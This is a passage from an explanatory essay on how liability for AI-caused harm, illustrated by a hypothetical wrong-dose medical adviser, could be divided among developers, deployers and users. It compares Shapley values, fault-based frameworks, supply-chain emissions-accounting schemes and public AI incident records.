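An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the adviser produces 100 wrong doses a year and flags all of them, but the doctors ignore the flags, so 100 patients get a wrong dose. The firm could instead have installed a filter that silently blocks 40 of the doses and flags none, leaving 60 that no doctor could spot. If the doctors count as one party, the firm's Shapley value is the average of the wrong doses it could have prevented by acting first (40) and by acting after the doctors had become attentive (none). The firm therefore bears 20 and the doctors bear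 the other 80. If the firm does install the filter, only 60 patients get a wrong dose, but the firm's blame rises to 30. The doctors can no longer prevent any of these errors alone, and eliminating them would require both parties to change, so the two split the 60 equally.

In their simulations, Triantafyllou and colleagues also examined a score based on the but-for test, which measures how much each agent could have improved the outcome alone. In a task with four agents, the scores added up to more than the total when any one agent could have prevented the failure, and no agent received any blame when two had to change together.

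Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise, "average participation", which never distributes more than the total but may distribute less. With linked safeguards, the developer would pay $33,333 and the other two parties about $19,048 each. The shortfall may be acceptable when explaining a failure, but here it would leave the patient to bear the remaining $28,571.

*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* is more favourable to the Shapley value. In its model, the rule gives injurers the best incentives, essentially because the victim receives full compensation. This suggests that the flaw need not matter in every liability case, but it does not refute the impossibility proof, which covers a different and much wider class of decisions.

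The 2021 study scored a group's average performance, but *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) assigns responsibility for specific events, as a court must. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) gives a reason to prefer the Shapley value to measures that consider only the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. Those measures rank a factor that could have done this in one way, involving three elements, above a factor that could have done it in hundreds of ways, each involving four.

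Legal scholars have tried to add fault to the calculation. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that a weighted Shapley value corresponds to the two steps proposed in an American restatement of tort law, which divides a loss first by causation and then by responsibility. Suppose that, with separate safeguards, a court weighted the fault of the developer, the firm and the doctor as 3, 2 and 1. They would pay $50,000, $33,333 and $16,667. Causation alone would have divided the loss equally, so the differences come entirely from the court's judgement of fault.

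### Grading the choices that each party made

A theory of how to grade fault therefore matters as much as the formula. Martin Hilbert, of the University of California, Davis, offers one in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (PNAS, October 2026). He argues that people make deliberate choices at five layers of every machine-learning system, and that each party's responsibility should depend on how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was.

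| Layer | Choice | In the dosing case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | what the system should optimise for | developer |
| 1 | training data, design and feedback | developer |
| 2 | application, audience and safeguards | software firm |
| 3 | the particular request | doctor |
| 4 | watching for harm and correcting it in use | doctor and software firm |

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every face knows what it will show, while the maker of a fair die chooses only the odds but can still foresee that somebody will have an unlucky streak. Likewise, the developer chose a process that gives wrong doses at some rate, though it did not choose this patient's dose. Its responsibility depends on what it knew or should have known about that rate, and on whether it warned others or could have used a safer design.

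The framework is better for identifying choices than for turning them into percentages. Hilbert wants each party's share of responsibility to be proportional to how much its intention shaped the output, but he gives no unit for measuring intention. He lists the division of shares in a supply chain as an unresolved problem and suggests several models for handling it, including compensation funds. The most specific choice and the best foresight may also belong to different parties. The doctor made the most specific choice by accepting this dose for this patient, but a developer that had hidden its test results was best able to foresee the error. Hilbert discloses that he has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.

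In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts use three observable features of an AI system as stand-ins for legal concepts: how it pursues goals for intent, how it predicts consequences for foresight, and what safety measures it contains for the standard of care. A causal graph then links these features to the developers, deployers and users behind them. The proposal would not make the system a legal person.

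In the dosing case, a court might find that the adviser had no upper limit on doses. This would be good evidence that somebody took too little care, but would not show whether the developer or the software firm should have set the limit. The court would need their contract and their messages to each other to decide that. The graph can help organise such evidence, but the court still has to decide how much weight to give each link.

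Jurors may also assign part of the fault to the AI system itself, which cannot pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, compares ways of reassigning that part. If the system received 15% of the fault, an equal split would add five percentage points each to the shares of the victim, the deployer and the user. According to the study, when a party cannot pay, American law much more commonly increases the other parties' existing shares in proportion. Under that method, a victim who had no share of the fault would still have none.

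### What would have happened otherwise

All these calculations depend on knowing what would have happened without each lapse. Experts can often judge this for a missing filter or a skipped doctor's check. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this approach for groups of AI agents, replacing each action with one that experts have marked as safe and recalculating the risk. But nobody can remove a single flaw from a trained model in isolation, because training it differently would alter many other answers and perhaps introduce new errors. Hilbert discusses a company's health chatbot that gives dangerous advice in reply to a neutral question. The harm was foreseeable, but no particular setting or parameter explains it. He recommends that the law presume a defect in such cases unless the company can show that it took adequate care and had no safer design available.

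Small differences in the assumed alternative can change the shares considerably. Suppose that, with separate safeguards, a more carefully trained model would still have had a 50% chance of giving the same wrong dose. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the Shapley value to such uncertain outcomes. The developer's share would fall from 1/3 to 1/6, or $16,667, and the firm and the doctor would pay $41,667 each. The parties would therefore have strong reason to dispute the 50% figure, and only the developer might be able to test it.

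In simulations by Triantafyllou and colleagues, calculating Shapley values from a single best estimate of how the agents behaved typically gave an agent too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. A more cautious method, which assigns each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, never gave an agent too much blame but left more of the total unassigned. The researchers base this method on the principle of the English jurist William Blackstone that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The method suits punishment better than compensation, because the injured person has to bear whatever share of the loss a court leaves unassigned.

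Even if we knew exactly what would have happened under each alternative, causal shares would not reflect the cost of preventing the injury. Suppose that, with separate safeguards, correcting the model would have cost the developer $500,000, while adding a filter would have cost the software firm $2,000. Each would still bear a third of the loss, as they would if the costs were reversed, because the formula depends only on how much harm each combination of lapses causes.

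## How emissions are attributed along supply chains

Environmental accountants start from the emissions released at each site and then decide, usually from sales records, whether the seller, the buyer or somebody further along the chain should count them. They mostly don't consider what would have happened otherwise. Their methods differ in how far along the chain, and in which direction, they assign emissions from the site that released them.

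### Producers, consumers and suppliers of income

Production-based accounting attributes emissions to the country that releases them. Governments use this method for the inventories they report under the UN climate convention, as Carbon Brief's *How to fairly share emissions from goods traded around the world* explains. It is meant to record what happens within each government's territory, where that government can regulate. But a country can meet its target by letting factories move abroad and importing what they make. *Sharing responsibility for trade-related emissions based on economic benefits* (Jakob, Ward and Steckel, 2020) points out that global emissions might then stay the same or even rise.

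Consumption-based accounting takes a country's own emissions, subtracts those from making its exports and adds those that other countries released to make its imports. The result is the emissions that a population's consumption causes anywhere in the world. *Shared producer and consumer responsibility* (Lenzen, Murray and colleagues, 2007) describes how Denmark imported hydroelectricity from Norway and Sweden in wet years and burned coal to export electricity in dry years. A pure production account would make Denmark look dirtier whenever its neighbours had less rain, so the official Danish inventory corrected for the electricity trade. For China, a large exporter, *Fairness in Emissions Accounting* (Düvel and García-Portela, 2026) gives annual emissions of 8 tonnes per person under production-based accounting and 7.2 under consumption-based accounting.

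Consumption-based accounting gives a country no credit for cleaning up its export industries, because it assigns those emissions to the countries that buy the goods. Jakob and colleagues add that exporters also benefit from polluting, which the method ignores.

Income-based accounting attributes emissions up the supply chain, to the people who supplied labour and capital. Suppose a mine sells coal to a power station abroad. The mining country's production account includes emissions from the mine's trucks but not from the power station, although the miners' wages and the owners' profits depend on somebody burning the coal. Income-based accounting assigns part of the power station's emissions to the mining country. This helps show the role of fuel exporters and investors, but it can make suppliers responsible for things their customers did without their knowledge.

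João Rodrigues and co-authors proposed in 2006 to assign each country the average of its consumption-based and income-based emissions totals. Lenzen and colleagues reject the underlying idea that producing and consuming should count symmetrically. Symmetry may suit whole countries, which do both, but many firms sell only to other firms, and many consumers have no job.

Producers and consumers both cause emissions, since producers burn the fuel and consumers' demand is the reason they burn it. Causation therefore can't settle the choice between them. Düvel and García-Portela instead ask who could have known about the damage and who could have avoided it, two conditions familiar from the problem of many hands. People in rich countries tend to know more about climate change, and more of their emissions come from luxuries they could give up. Consumption-based accounting assigns relatively more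 emissions to rich countries, so Düvel and García-Portela prefer it, though only as the better of two simple methods.

Düvel and García-Portela use consumption as a proxy for knowledge and choice, but a poor person in a rich country may have had neither. They answer that governments can share the burden fairly at home, for instance by taxing the emissions of the rich. They also accept that nobody is morally responsible for very early emissions, such as those of the 1950s, and would divide the cost of any remaining harm under another principle, such as ability to pay.

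### Scopes 1, 2 and 3

Companies generally follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards that two organisations, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, launched in 1998. It sorts a company's emissions into three "scopes". For a bakery, they would be:

- **Scope 1:** emissions from sources that the company owns or controls, such as gas burned in its ovens.
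- **Scope 2:** emissions from generating the energy it buys, such as electricity for its lights.
- **Scope 3:** all other emissions upstream and downstream of the company, from growing the wheat to disposing of the bread bags.

Scope 1 resembles production-based accounting, applied to a company instead of a country. Scope 3 has 15 categories, including purchased goods, transport and investments. ESG Today's *GHG Protocol Outlines Proposed Changes to Scope 3 Reporting Standard* notes that Scope 3 typically accounts for most of a company's footprint and is often the hardest part to measure, because the company does not control the sources.

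The scopes are meant to help each company understand and reduce the emissions connected with its business, not to divide total emissions among companies. The power station's Scope 1 emissions are also part of the bakery's Scope 2. Critics such as the GHG Management Institute, in *What is GHG Accounting?*, object that Scope 3 lets several companies claim responsibility for the same emissions.

Companies can calculate their Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, while the market-based method uses the company's electricity contracts. A bakery on a grid powered mostly by coal can therefore report high emissions under the first method and none under the second, if it has bought wind farm certificates to cover all its electricity.

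These choices matter more as reporting becomes compulsory. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) says that over 22,000 companies disclosed environmental data through the reporting platform CDP in 2025, and that a Californian programme will require companies to disclose all three scopes. Yet Sustainability Online's *Why corporate definitions of Scope 3 emissions differ* (2026) warns investors that two companies in the same sector with similar operations can report different Scope 3 totals.

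In March 2026 the GHG Protocol released draft changes to its 2011 Scope 3 standard. Verdantix's *What The GHG Protocol Scope 3 Revisions Mean For Businesses* (2026) highlights a 95% threshold, which would require companies to cover nearly all of their Scope 3 emissions, and a rule that they report figures separately by the type of data used. Terrascope, which sells carbon-accounting software, says Scope 3 reporting would also become a required part of a company's emissions inventory.

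None of this is in force. In July 2026 the GHG Protocol decided to merge its corporate standards with the corporate standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It now plans a public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the last quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). Respondents to an earlier consultation on Scope 2 disagreed about what the figures were for, and the GHG Protocol is considering whether to offer several reporting methods.

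### Sharing a total: the glass jar

Lenzen and colleagues developed their scheme in response to a dispute over another measure, the ecological footprint, which expresses environmental damage as an area of land. The people drafting its standards wanted companies as well as consumers to report footprints, each footprint to cover a product's whole life, and all the footprints together to match the national total. Lenzen and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, only two of these three goals can be met at once.

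In one example, a sand mine supplies a glass maker, which supplies a container firm, which supplies a food manufacturer, which sells a jar of food to the consumer. The four firms have on-site footprints of 8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 hectares, a total of 8.8, and the consumer has none. If every party reported its own footprint plus everything upstream, the figures would be 8, 8.4, 8.6, 8.8 and 8.8, which add up to 42.6.

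Full producer responsibility avoids this by assigning each firm only its on-site footprint, but then nobody's figure covers the whole chain. Full consumer responsibility assigns all 8.8 hectares to the consumer and leaves the firms with nothing to report. Lenzen and colleagues look for a rule between the two, reasoning that the supplier does the damage and the buyer asks for the product.

Under the simplest such rule, each firm adds its own footprint to what it receives, keeps half of the total and passes on the rest. The mine keeps 4 of its 8 hectares and passes 4 to the glass maker. The glass maker adds 0.4, keeps 2.2 and passes on 2.2. The container firm adds 0.2 and keeps 1.2. The food manufacturer adds 0.2, keeps 0.7 and passes the remaining 0.7 to the consumer. Every party has a share, and the shares add up to 8.8 hectares.

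But if the food manufacturer starts selling through an agent that adds no value and does no damage, the agent receives 0.7 hectares, keeps 0.35 and passes 0.35 to the consumer. The consumer's share has halved, although the consumer is eating the same food, and a second agent would halve it again.

Lenzen and colleagues warn that a fixed split encourages companies to break themselves up for reporting purposes. The incentive depends on whether the owner has to report for both parts. If the food manufacturer owned the agent, the two together would carry 1.05 hectares instead of 0.7. Merging would lower companies' combined total more reliably. If the container firm and the food manufacturer merged, they would carry 1.3 hectares instead of 1.9, and the consumer would carry the other 0.6. The count of firms that poisoned a river also rewarded mergers.

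An earlier method that Lenzen and colleagues describe has the same problem as splitting by halves. It adds up emissions along the chain, then scales the running totals down so that they sum to actual emissions. Three firms that emit 50, 30 and 20 units have running totals of 50, 80 and 100, which scale down to 22, 35 and 43. When an agent that emits nothing joins the end of the chain, the original firms' shares fall to about 15, 24 and 30, and the agent gets 30.

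### The value-added rule

To repair the fixed split, Lenzen and colleagues let the retained fraction vary from firm to firm:

fraction retained by i = vᵢ / (xᵢ − Tᵢᵢ)

Here vᵢ is value added, which is what a firm's output sells for minus what the firm paid other firms for inputs. The denominator is net output, which is total output (xᵢ) minus sales within the same industry (Tᵢᵢ). In the example, the mine adds $0.8 million of value and has a net output of $1.6 million, so it retains 50%. The glass maker also retains 50% ($1.6 million out of $3.2 million), the container firm 60% ($4.8 million out of $8 million) and the food manufacturer 64% ($14 million out of $22 million).

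| Party | Full producer | Full consumer | 50–50 | 50–50 with agent | Value added, with or without agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand mine | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Glass maker | 0.4 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Container firm | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Food manufacturer | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Agent | – | – | – | 0.35 | 0 |
| Consumer | 0 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

An agent that adds no value retains none of the footprint, so the consumer's share stays at 0.42 hectares however many such agents there are. An agent that raised the price from $22 million to $24 million would retain a twelfth of the footprint passed to it, or about 0.04 hectares. Mergers still change the shares slightly. By the same arithmetic, a merged container firm and food manufacturer would carry 2.22 hectares instead of 2.18, because the merged firm would retain a larger fraction of the food factory's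 own footprint.

Another reason for the rule, besides consistency, is that a firm that adds a lot of value has usually transformed its inputs, which Lenzen and colleagues take as a sign that it controls production. A firm that adds little is more like an agent passing goods along.

Some of the businesses, public bodies and campaign groups consulted on the idea objected that value added depends on prices, which reflect demand and scarcity as well as control. A fashionable brand could raise its prices, and so its retained fraction, without gaining any control over its suppliers. One suggestion was to use operating surplus instead, because a firm can choose to spend it on reducing damage. But this would lose some of the consistency that the value-added rule was designed to provide.

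A more serious objection is that a destructive industry keeps little responsibility for its damage if it earns very little. If the mine's value added were only a tenth of its net output, it would retain 0.8 of its 8 hectares and pass 7.2 to the glass maker. Lenzen and colleagues accept this result. They assign responsibility by knowledge and influence, not by damage done, and say that most of it should lie with the industries whose demand led to the mining. That is convincing if the buyers dictate how the mine works, but much less so if the mine could cheaply do less damage and chooses not to, because low earnings do not prove a lack of control.

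Others worried about how sharing responsibility would affect existing commitments. One organisation already accepted full responsibility for its upstream emissions and feared that a sudden fall in its figures would look suspicious. Campaigners who had taught jewellery buyers to feel responsible for conditions in gold mines might not want to tell them that they now had only a share of that responsibility. Some participants preferred the neutral word "allocation" to "responsibility". Lenzen and colleagues reply that people will inevitably take a footprint as a call for somebody to act, and that any way of dividing a supply chain into shares involves a value judgement.

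Value added can also be used to divide the total in one step, without passing any of it along the chain. *Value added-based carbon responsibility* (Pinero, Wieland and colleagues) allocates all the emissions in a chain in proportion to each party's share of the total value added. In the glass-jar chain, the food manufacturer earns $14 million of the $22 million in value added, so this method would assign it 5.6 hectares instead of 0.74. The mine would carry only 0.32, as would its suppliers, which the original example leaves out.

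Income-based accounting would give almost the reverse. It divides the damage at each site among the people who earned income there or further upstream, so the mine and its suppliers would be assigned about 4.1 hectares each and the food manufacturer about 0.13. Both calculations assign nothing to the consumer. An accountant can therefore use the same accounts to assign most of the jar's footprint to either end of the chain, depending on what they think income shows.

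### Discounting by distance

Another approach starts from properties that a fair scheme should have and works out which formulas satisfy them. van den Ende and Laplace Mermoud (2023), in *A Responsibility Value for Digraphs*, want all emissions to be shared out exactly once, and they want responsibility to fade with distance. A party that buys from nobody should bear no indirect responsibility, and two parties with identical trading links should bear the same amount of it. Their formula for party i is:

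ρᵢ = γ Σₖ (1 − γ)ᵏ Σₚ (Aᵏ)ₚᵢ ι(p)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction that a party retains, and ι(p) is the damage that party p does on site. The matrix A gives the proportion of each party's sales that goes to each buyer, and (Aᵏ)ₚᵢ is the proportion of p's output that reaches i after k sales. With k = 0, the formula gives a party's responsibility for the damage on its own site. Each further sale multiplies the weight by (1 − γ), which economists call exponential discounting.

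Applying the formula to the glass jar shows what γ does. The figures below are hectares, calculated for three values of γ.

| Party | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand mine | 6.40 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| Glass maker | 1.60 | 2.20 | 1.36 |
| Container firm | 0.48 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Food manufacturer | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Consumer | 0.06 | 0.70 | 3.77 |

As γ approaches 1, the result approaches full producer responsibility, and as γ approaches 0, it approaches full consumer responsibility. When γ is 0.5, the result is the 50–50 split, so the intermediary problem returns, because the formula counts sales and an idle agent adds a sale. Temurshoev and Miller also use distance, but they use it to set the fraction each industry retains in the scheme of Lenzen and colleagues. They base this fraction on the industry's average distance from the suppliers of its labour and capital.

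Van den Ende, Mandel and Rusinowska (2025) prove a stronger result in a later paper, *Network-based allocation of responsibility for greenhouse gas emissions*. They show that any measure of responsibility that satisfies a certain set of axioms must discount upstream and downstream emissions exponentially. The axioms are standard in the study of networks and decisions, and they consider them consistent with legal principles. The measure is a weighted average of two network scores, one for each direction. It includes Scope 1, consumption-based accounting and income-based accounting as special cases, and gives Scope 3 a precise meaning without double-counting.

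Van den Ende and colleagues then applied the measure to countries and to industries in the United States. As indirect emissions counted for more, responsibility fell for those that mainly produced emissions and rose for those that mainly consumed them. For a third group, in the middle of the supply chains, responsibility did not move steadily in either direction. The glass maker is a small example, with a share that rises from 0.4 hectares when γ is 1 to 2.2 when γ is 0.5, then falls to nothing when γ is 0.

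The proof greatly reduces the number of possible formulas, but it leaves the discount rate, γ, open. Van den Ende and Laplace Mermoud discuss a seller that does all the damage and a buyer that takes all its output. If γ is below one half, the buyer bears more responsibility than the seller. This could seem unreasonable, because the buyer polluted nothing, or fair, because the seller would stop if its only customer left. They regard the choice of γ as a moral or political question. The choice matters most when money is at stake, and van den Ende and colleagues suggest using their measure in claims for climate-related loss and damage.

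The Shapley value is another rule that assigns every part of a total exactly once. *Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* uses it to divide emissions that firms produce jointly, when either a regulator taxes the firms or the firms set a carbon price among themselves.

### Dividing by benefit

Jakob and colleagues think earlier sharing rules tend to be ad hoc and lack a foundation in economic theory. They propose dividing responsibility for the emissions from trade according to how much exporters and importers each gain from not having to pay for the damage.

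To measure those gains, they imagine a world with a carbon price. Exporters would receive less for their goods and importers would pay more, and the two sides would trade less. The loss to each side is the benefit it now enjoys because pollution is free. Its size depends on elasticities, which measure by what percentage exports or imports change when the price changes by 1%. With an export elasticity σ, an import elasticity δ (a negative number) and a carbon price that raises the importer's price by a fraction t above the exporter's, the losses are:

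exporter's loss = [1 − (1 + t)^(δ(1 + σ)/(σ − δ))] / (1 + σ)

importer's loss = [(1 + t)^(σ(1 + δ)/(σ − δ)) − 1] / (1 + δ)

The exporter's share of the emissions is its loss divided by the combined losses of the exporter and importer. When t is small, this share is close to |δ| / (σ + |δ|). If the export elasticity σ were 1 and the import elasticity δ were −3, the exporter would bear about three-quarters of the emissions. The less flexible side bears more because it could less easily avoid the carbon price.

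Jakob and colleagues applied the method to trade data for 2014, assuming a carbon price of $50 per tonne. Making China's exports to the United States released 375 million tonnes of CO₂, and the method assigned 56% of this to the United States and 44% to China. It assigned Russia 87% of the emissions from making its exports to the European Union. Russia's export elasticity was only 0.22, the lowest in the sample, perhaps because it depends on selling natural resources.

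Several simplifications limit the conclusions these figures can support. In the model, firms can trade less but cannot switch to cleaner technology. Each country has only one elasticity for all its exports and one for all its imports, although trade in steel surely responds to prices differently from trade in software. Jakob and colleagues also left out carbon prices that some regions already charged, though adding projected prices for 2030 hardly changed the results. They present the work mainly as a conceptual contribution.

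Düvel and García-Portela have a more basic objection to dividing emissions by benefit. In their analogy, friends who agree to split a restaurant bill by how much each enjoyed the meal have no reason to work out who ordered which dish. Likewise, if climate duties should depend on benefit, governments can divide the costs directly without assigning emissions to anyone. Jakob and colleagues could reply that international agreements set targets for emissions, so benefits have to be reflected in emissions accounts.

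The two papers also conflict over parties that have few alternatives. Düvel and García-Portela hold that a party is less responsible for emissions it cannot easily avoid, whereas the benefit rule assigns a larger share of responsibility to a country that cannot easily change what it exports. A poor country that depends on one polluting export might therefore have a good excuse under the first view but bear most of the responsibility under the second.

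### Credits and penalties for trade

Jakob and colleagues imagine a world with a carbon price, while other economists compare actual trade with a world without trade. One such scheme, the emission responsibility allotment, is meant to reward countries for trade that lowers global emissions. It adapts David Ricardo's theory of trade so that countries would specialise in what they can make most cleanly instead of most cheaply.

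The scheme starts from each country's consumption-based total. It then compares the emissions from making the goods that two countries sold each other with what they would have been if each importer had made the goods itself. Suppose a country imports goods whose production released 30,000 tonnes, and making them at home would have released 50,000. The trade saved 20,000 tonnes, so the importer and the exporter each get a credit of 10,000. If the trade had added emissions, each would get a penalty. In symbols, country R's allotment is:

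consumption-based total + ½ Σₛ Σᵢ (eᵢᴿ − eᵢˢ)(yᵢᴿˢ − yᵢˢᴿ) − a

The sums run over every trading partner S and every product i. The term eᵢᴿ is the global emissions from making one dollar's worth of the finished product in R, and yᵢᴿˢ is R's sales of it to S. The last term, a, is the average effect of trade per country. Subtracting it makes the credits and penalties cancel out, so the allotments still add up to global emissions.

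For 2009, the allotments of most countries were very close to their consumption-based totals. China had a penalty of 129 million tonnes and the United States one of 72 million, largely because of their trade with each other. The small adjustments for most countries would give their governments little reason to change their trade. Governments could multiply all the credits and penalties by two or ten without changing the global total, but the formula doesn't determine which multiple to use.

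Subtracting the average can also penalize a country for trade that reduced global emissions, if the average country's trade reduced them more. The comparison with production at home is sometimes artificial. It makes sense for steel, which many countries can produce, but a figure for bananas grown in Norway would depend almost entirely on assumptions about greenhouses.

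## Applying the emissions schemes to AI harm

To apply an emissions scheme to the dosing case, an accountant would replace the tonnes of gas with the patient's $100,000 loss, and the firms that make and sell a product with the developer, the software firm and the doctor. As with the glass jar, who pays then depends largely on the choice of scheme.

### Who pays under each scheme

Production-based accounting records a tonne of emissions where it is released. The equivalent for AI is to record a harm where it reaches the victim, so the doctor, who made the final decision, bears the whole loss. If the software sent prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, the software firm would bear it instead. In either case, the developer would bear none of the loss, however bad its model.

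Consumption-based accounting assigns emissions to the final buyer. If that is the doctor who bought the adviser, the doctor again bears the whole loss, this time because the software firm built the product for doctors. But the patient bought a consultation from the doctor, so applying the scheme consistently would assign the loss to the person who was injured. Victims may have to bear part of a loss if they were careless, but surely they should not bear it because they were the last customer.

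Income-based accounting moves the loss towards those who supplied the enabling inputs, which are the developer and its suppliers of data and computing power. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) suggests something similar for environmental damage: stricter supply-chain laws under which AI companies would report more of their downstream Scope 3 impacts, to encourage them to give up unsustainable business. A developer that reported injuries this way would count every wrong dose from every adviser built on its model, and the company that rented it computing power would count the same doses again. This double counting may be acceptable in a report, but it cannot be used to decide how much each party owes the patient.

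A sharing rule spreads the loss over several parties. Suppose the developer charges the software firm $10 per consultation and the firm charges the doctor $40. If the developer buys nothing from other companies, it adds $10 of value and the firm adds $30. Under a value-added split, the developer would pay 25% of the loss, or $25,000, and the firm 75%, or $75,000. The step-by-step method gives the same result if the whole loss starts with the software firm, which keeps 30/40 of it and passes the rest upstream. For the glass jar, the one-step and step-by-step methods gave very different results because most of the damage arose at the start of the chain.

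### A shell company and a free model

Under a simpler sharing rule, each company would bear half of the liability that reaches it and pass the other half upstream, and the last company would bear all that reaches it. The software firm and the developer would then bear 50% each. But the developer could set up a shell reseller that buys access to the model for $10 and sells it to the software firm for the same price. The firm would still bear 50%, but the reseller would bear 25% and the developer only 25%. A second reseller would cut the developer's share to 12.5%. If the resellers had no money, the patient would never receive the resellers' share.

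Under the value-added split, the reseller owes nothing because it adds no value, and the developer and the software firm still owe 25% and 75%.

The value-added split fails a different test, because a developer that gives its model away owes nothing. Suppose the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) for anyone to download free. The software firm still charges $40 and now adds all the value, so it owes the full $100,000. If the developer paid for computing power, its value added would strictly be negative, because it has no sales to offset the cost.

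The table gives the developer's share of the loss in these illustrations.

| Rule | Model sold for $10 | With a shell reseller | Model given away free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss stays where the harm occurs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keep half, pass half upstream | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Value added | 25% | 25% | 0% |

Lenzen and colleagues accepted a similar result for destructive industries with low earnings, because they treat value added as a sign of control. Their reasoning is partly persuasive here, since a firm that downloads a model can examine and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. But the developer had the same control over the training data whether it gave the model away or charged $10 for it. If the developer also hid test results that showed errors with this drug, assigning it no share of the responsibility is plainly wrong.

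Passing shares upstream also assumes that the parties can be put in order from upstream to downstream. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search of over 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations, and it describes a network rather than a line. One company may rent out computing power, train models and sell applications, and data from users often flows back to improve the models. Where the links form a loop, no party is clearly upstream of another.

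Shares can still be calculated when the supply chain contains a loop, but the results can be odd. Suppose that doctors send the developer their corrections, which it uses as training data. The doctors are now its suppliers, so half of the responsibility that reaches the developer passes to them, and half of that returns to the software firm that supplied the adviser. If this cycle repeats indefinitely, the shares approach about 57% for the firm, 29% for the developer and 14% for the doctors, who receive a share because they helped to improve the model. Incomplete information is a bigger obstacle. Public documents omit private deals, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge, so an outsider could not find every party that ought to have a share.

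### Where tonnes and injuries differ

A tonne of gas counts the same under an emissions scheme whether the operator that released it was careful or careless, but liability for AI harm often depends on fault. Prices do not reflect fault, so under the value-added split the developer would owe 25% whether it had tested the model thoroughly or hidden its test results. Hilbert argues that if a downstream party strips the safeguards from a model, the developer's liability should fall and the deployer's or user's should rise. Removing the safeguards would not change the value-added shares unless the price also changed.

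Emissions from separate sites also add up. If the sand mine parks its trucks, the total falls by the trucks' emissions, whatever the glass maker does. An overdose that required three lapses cannot be divided this way. Hilbert suggests Superfund, the American law on cleaning up contaminated sites, as a working model for dividing liability in a supply chain. In his account, each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. The shares would be harder to transfer to AI than the burden of proof, because in a cleanup case a court can at least compare how much waste each company dumped.

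The emissions schemes apply to AI's electricity use without the adaptation that other AI harms require. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* notes that one prompt may have a nearly negligible impact, while forecasters expect the total energy use of AI data centres to more than quadruple between 2024 and 2030.

Tonnes of carbon dioxide are also interchangeable, so a company can make up for releasing one by removing another elsewhere. The software firm cannot make up for this patient's overdose by preventing somebody else's, and there is no obvious exchange rate between an overdose, a wrongful arrest and a faked nude photograph. Courts can express many such harms in dollars, which provides a common unit for payment but does not make the harms alike.

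Nobody can identify the victim of a particular tonne of emissions, but the patient is identifiable and wants the whole $100,000. If an accountant assigns emissions to a bankrupt firm, the account still balances, but a patient whose compensation depends on a bankrupt firm goes unpaid. Some AI harms are more like emissions, such as disinformation, which can come from many contributors and affect a whole population.

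But such harms are much harder to measure than emissions, which accountants can calculate from the fuel a site burns. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how an AI harm reaches a public database only if somebody detects it, recognises it as an AI failure, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report. In one of its examples, a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country, but no claimant can afford to pursue the matter and no journalist covers it. The system eventually goes out of use without anyone having identified the pattern. The dosing error could also go uncounted if the doctor recorded it as an ordinary prescribing mistake.

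### What the public record contains

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI incidents with company disclosures. It compares 9,001 incidents from three public databases, going back to 2016, with filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which companies must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filed both before and after the incident.

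A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled each incident from the database records and news articles, and had to support every label with a quotation. The labels follow the AI Act's terms, so the doctor would count as the "deployer" and the software firm as the "provider". The developer would be an "upstream provider", meaning the supplier of the component that failed. The researchers checked the labels against a human coder's on 100 incidents and had a second model relabel a tenth of the incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement between the two models was 0.86 to 0.92 on who had provided a system, but 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed it.

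Allmendinger and colleagues give no overall figure for how often the coders could identify each party. Their nearest figure is for malicious use, such as fraud. In 1,706 of 3,828 such incidents (45%), the records did not include the name of any organisation that had provided or deployed the system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) gives more general figures for 962 incidents in one of the three databases. The developer and the deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of them, so there was no responsibility to divide between the two. Neither was known in 9.4%, and four-fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes.

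The 2026 study's main analysis leaves out upstream providers, and a separate check that included them added only 53 incidents to the 1,901. This small increase is weak evidence that upstream providers seldom contribute to harm, because news reports may not mention whose model a service runs on, and the sample excludes companies that do not file with the SEC. The excluded companies include OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

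In 950 of the 1,901 incidents, the companies disclosed the relevant type of risk neither beforehand nor in their next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies had disclosed the risk in advance in 58% of incidents when they provided the system, 38% when they both provided and deployed it, and 24% when they only deployed it. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

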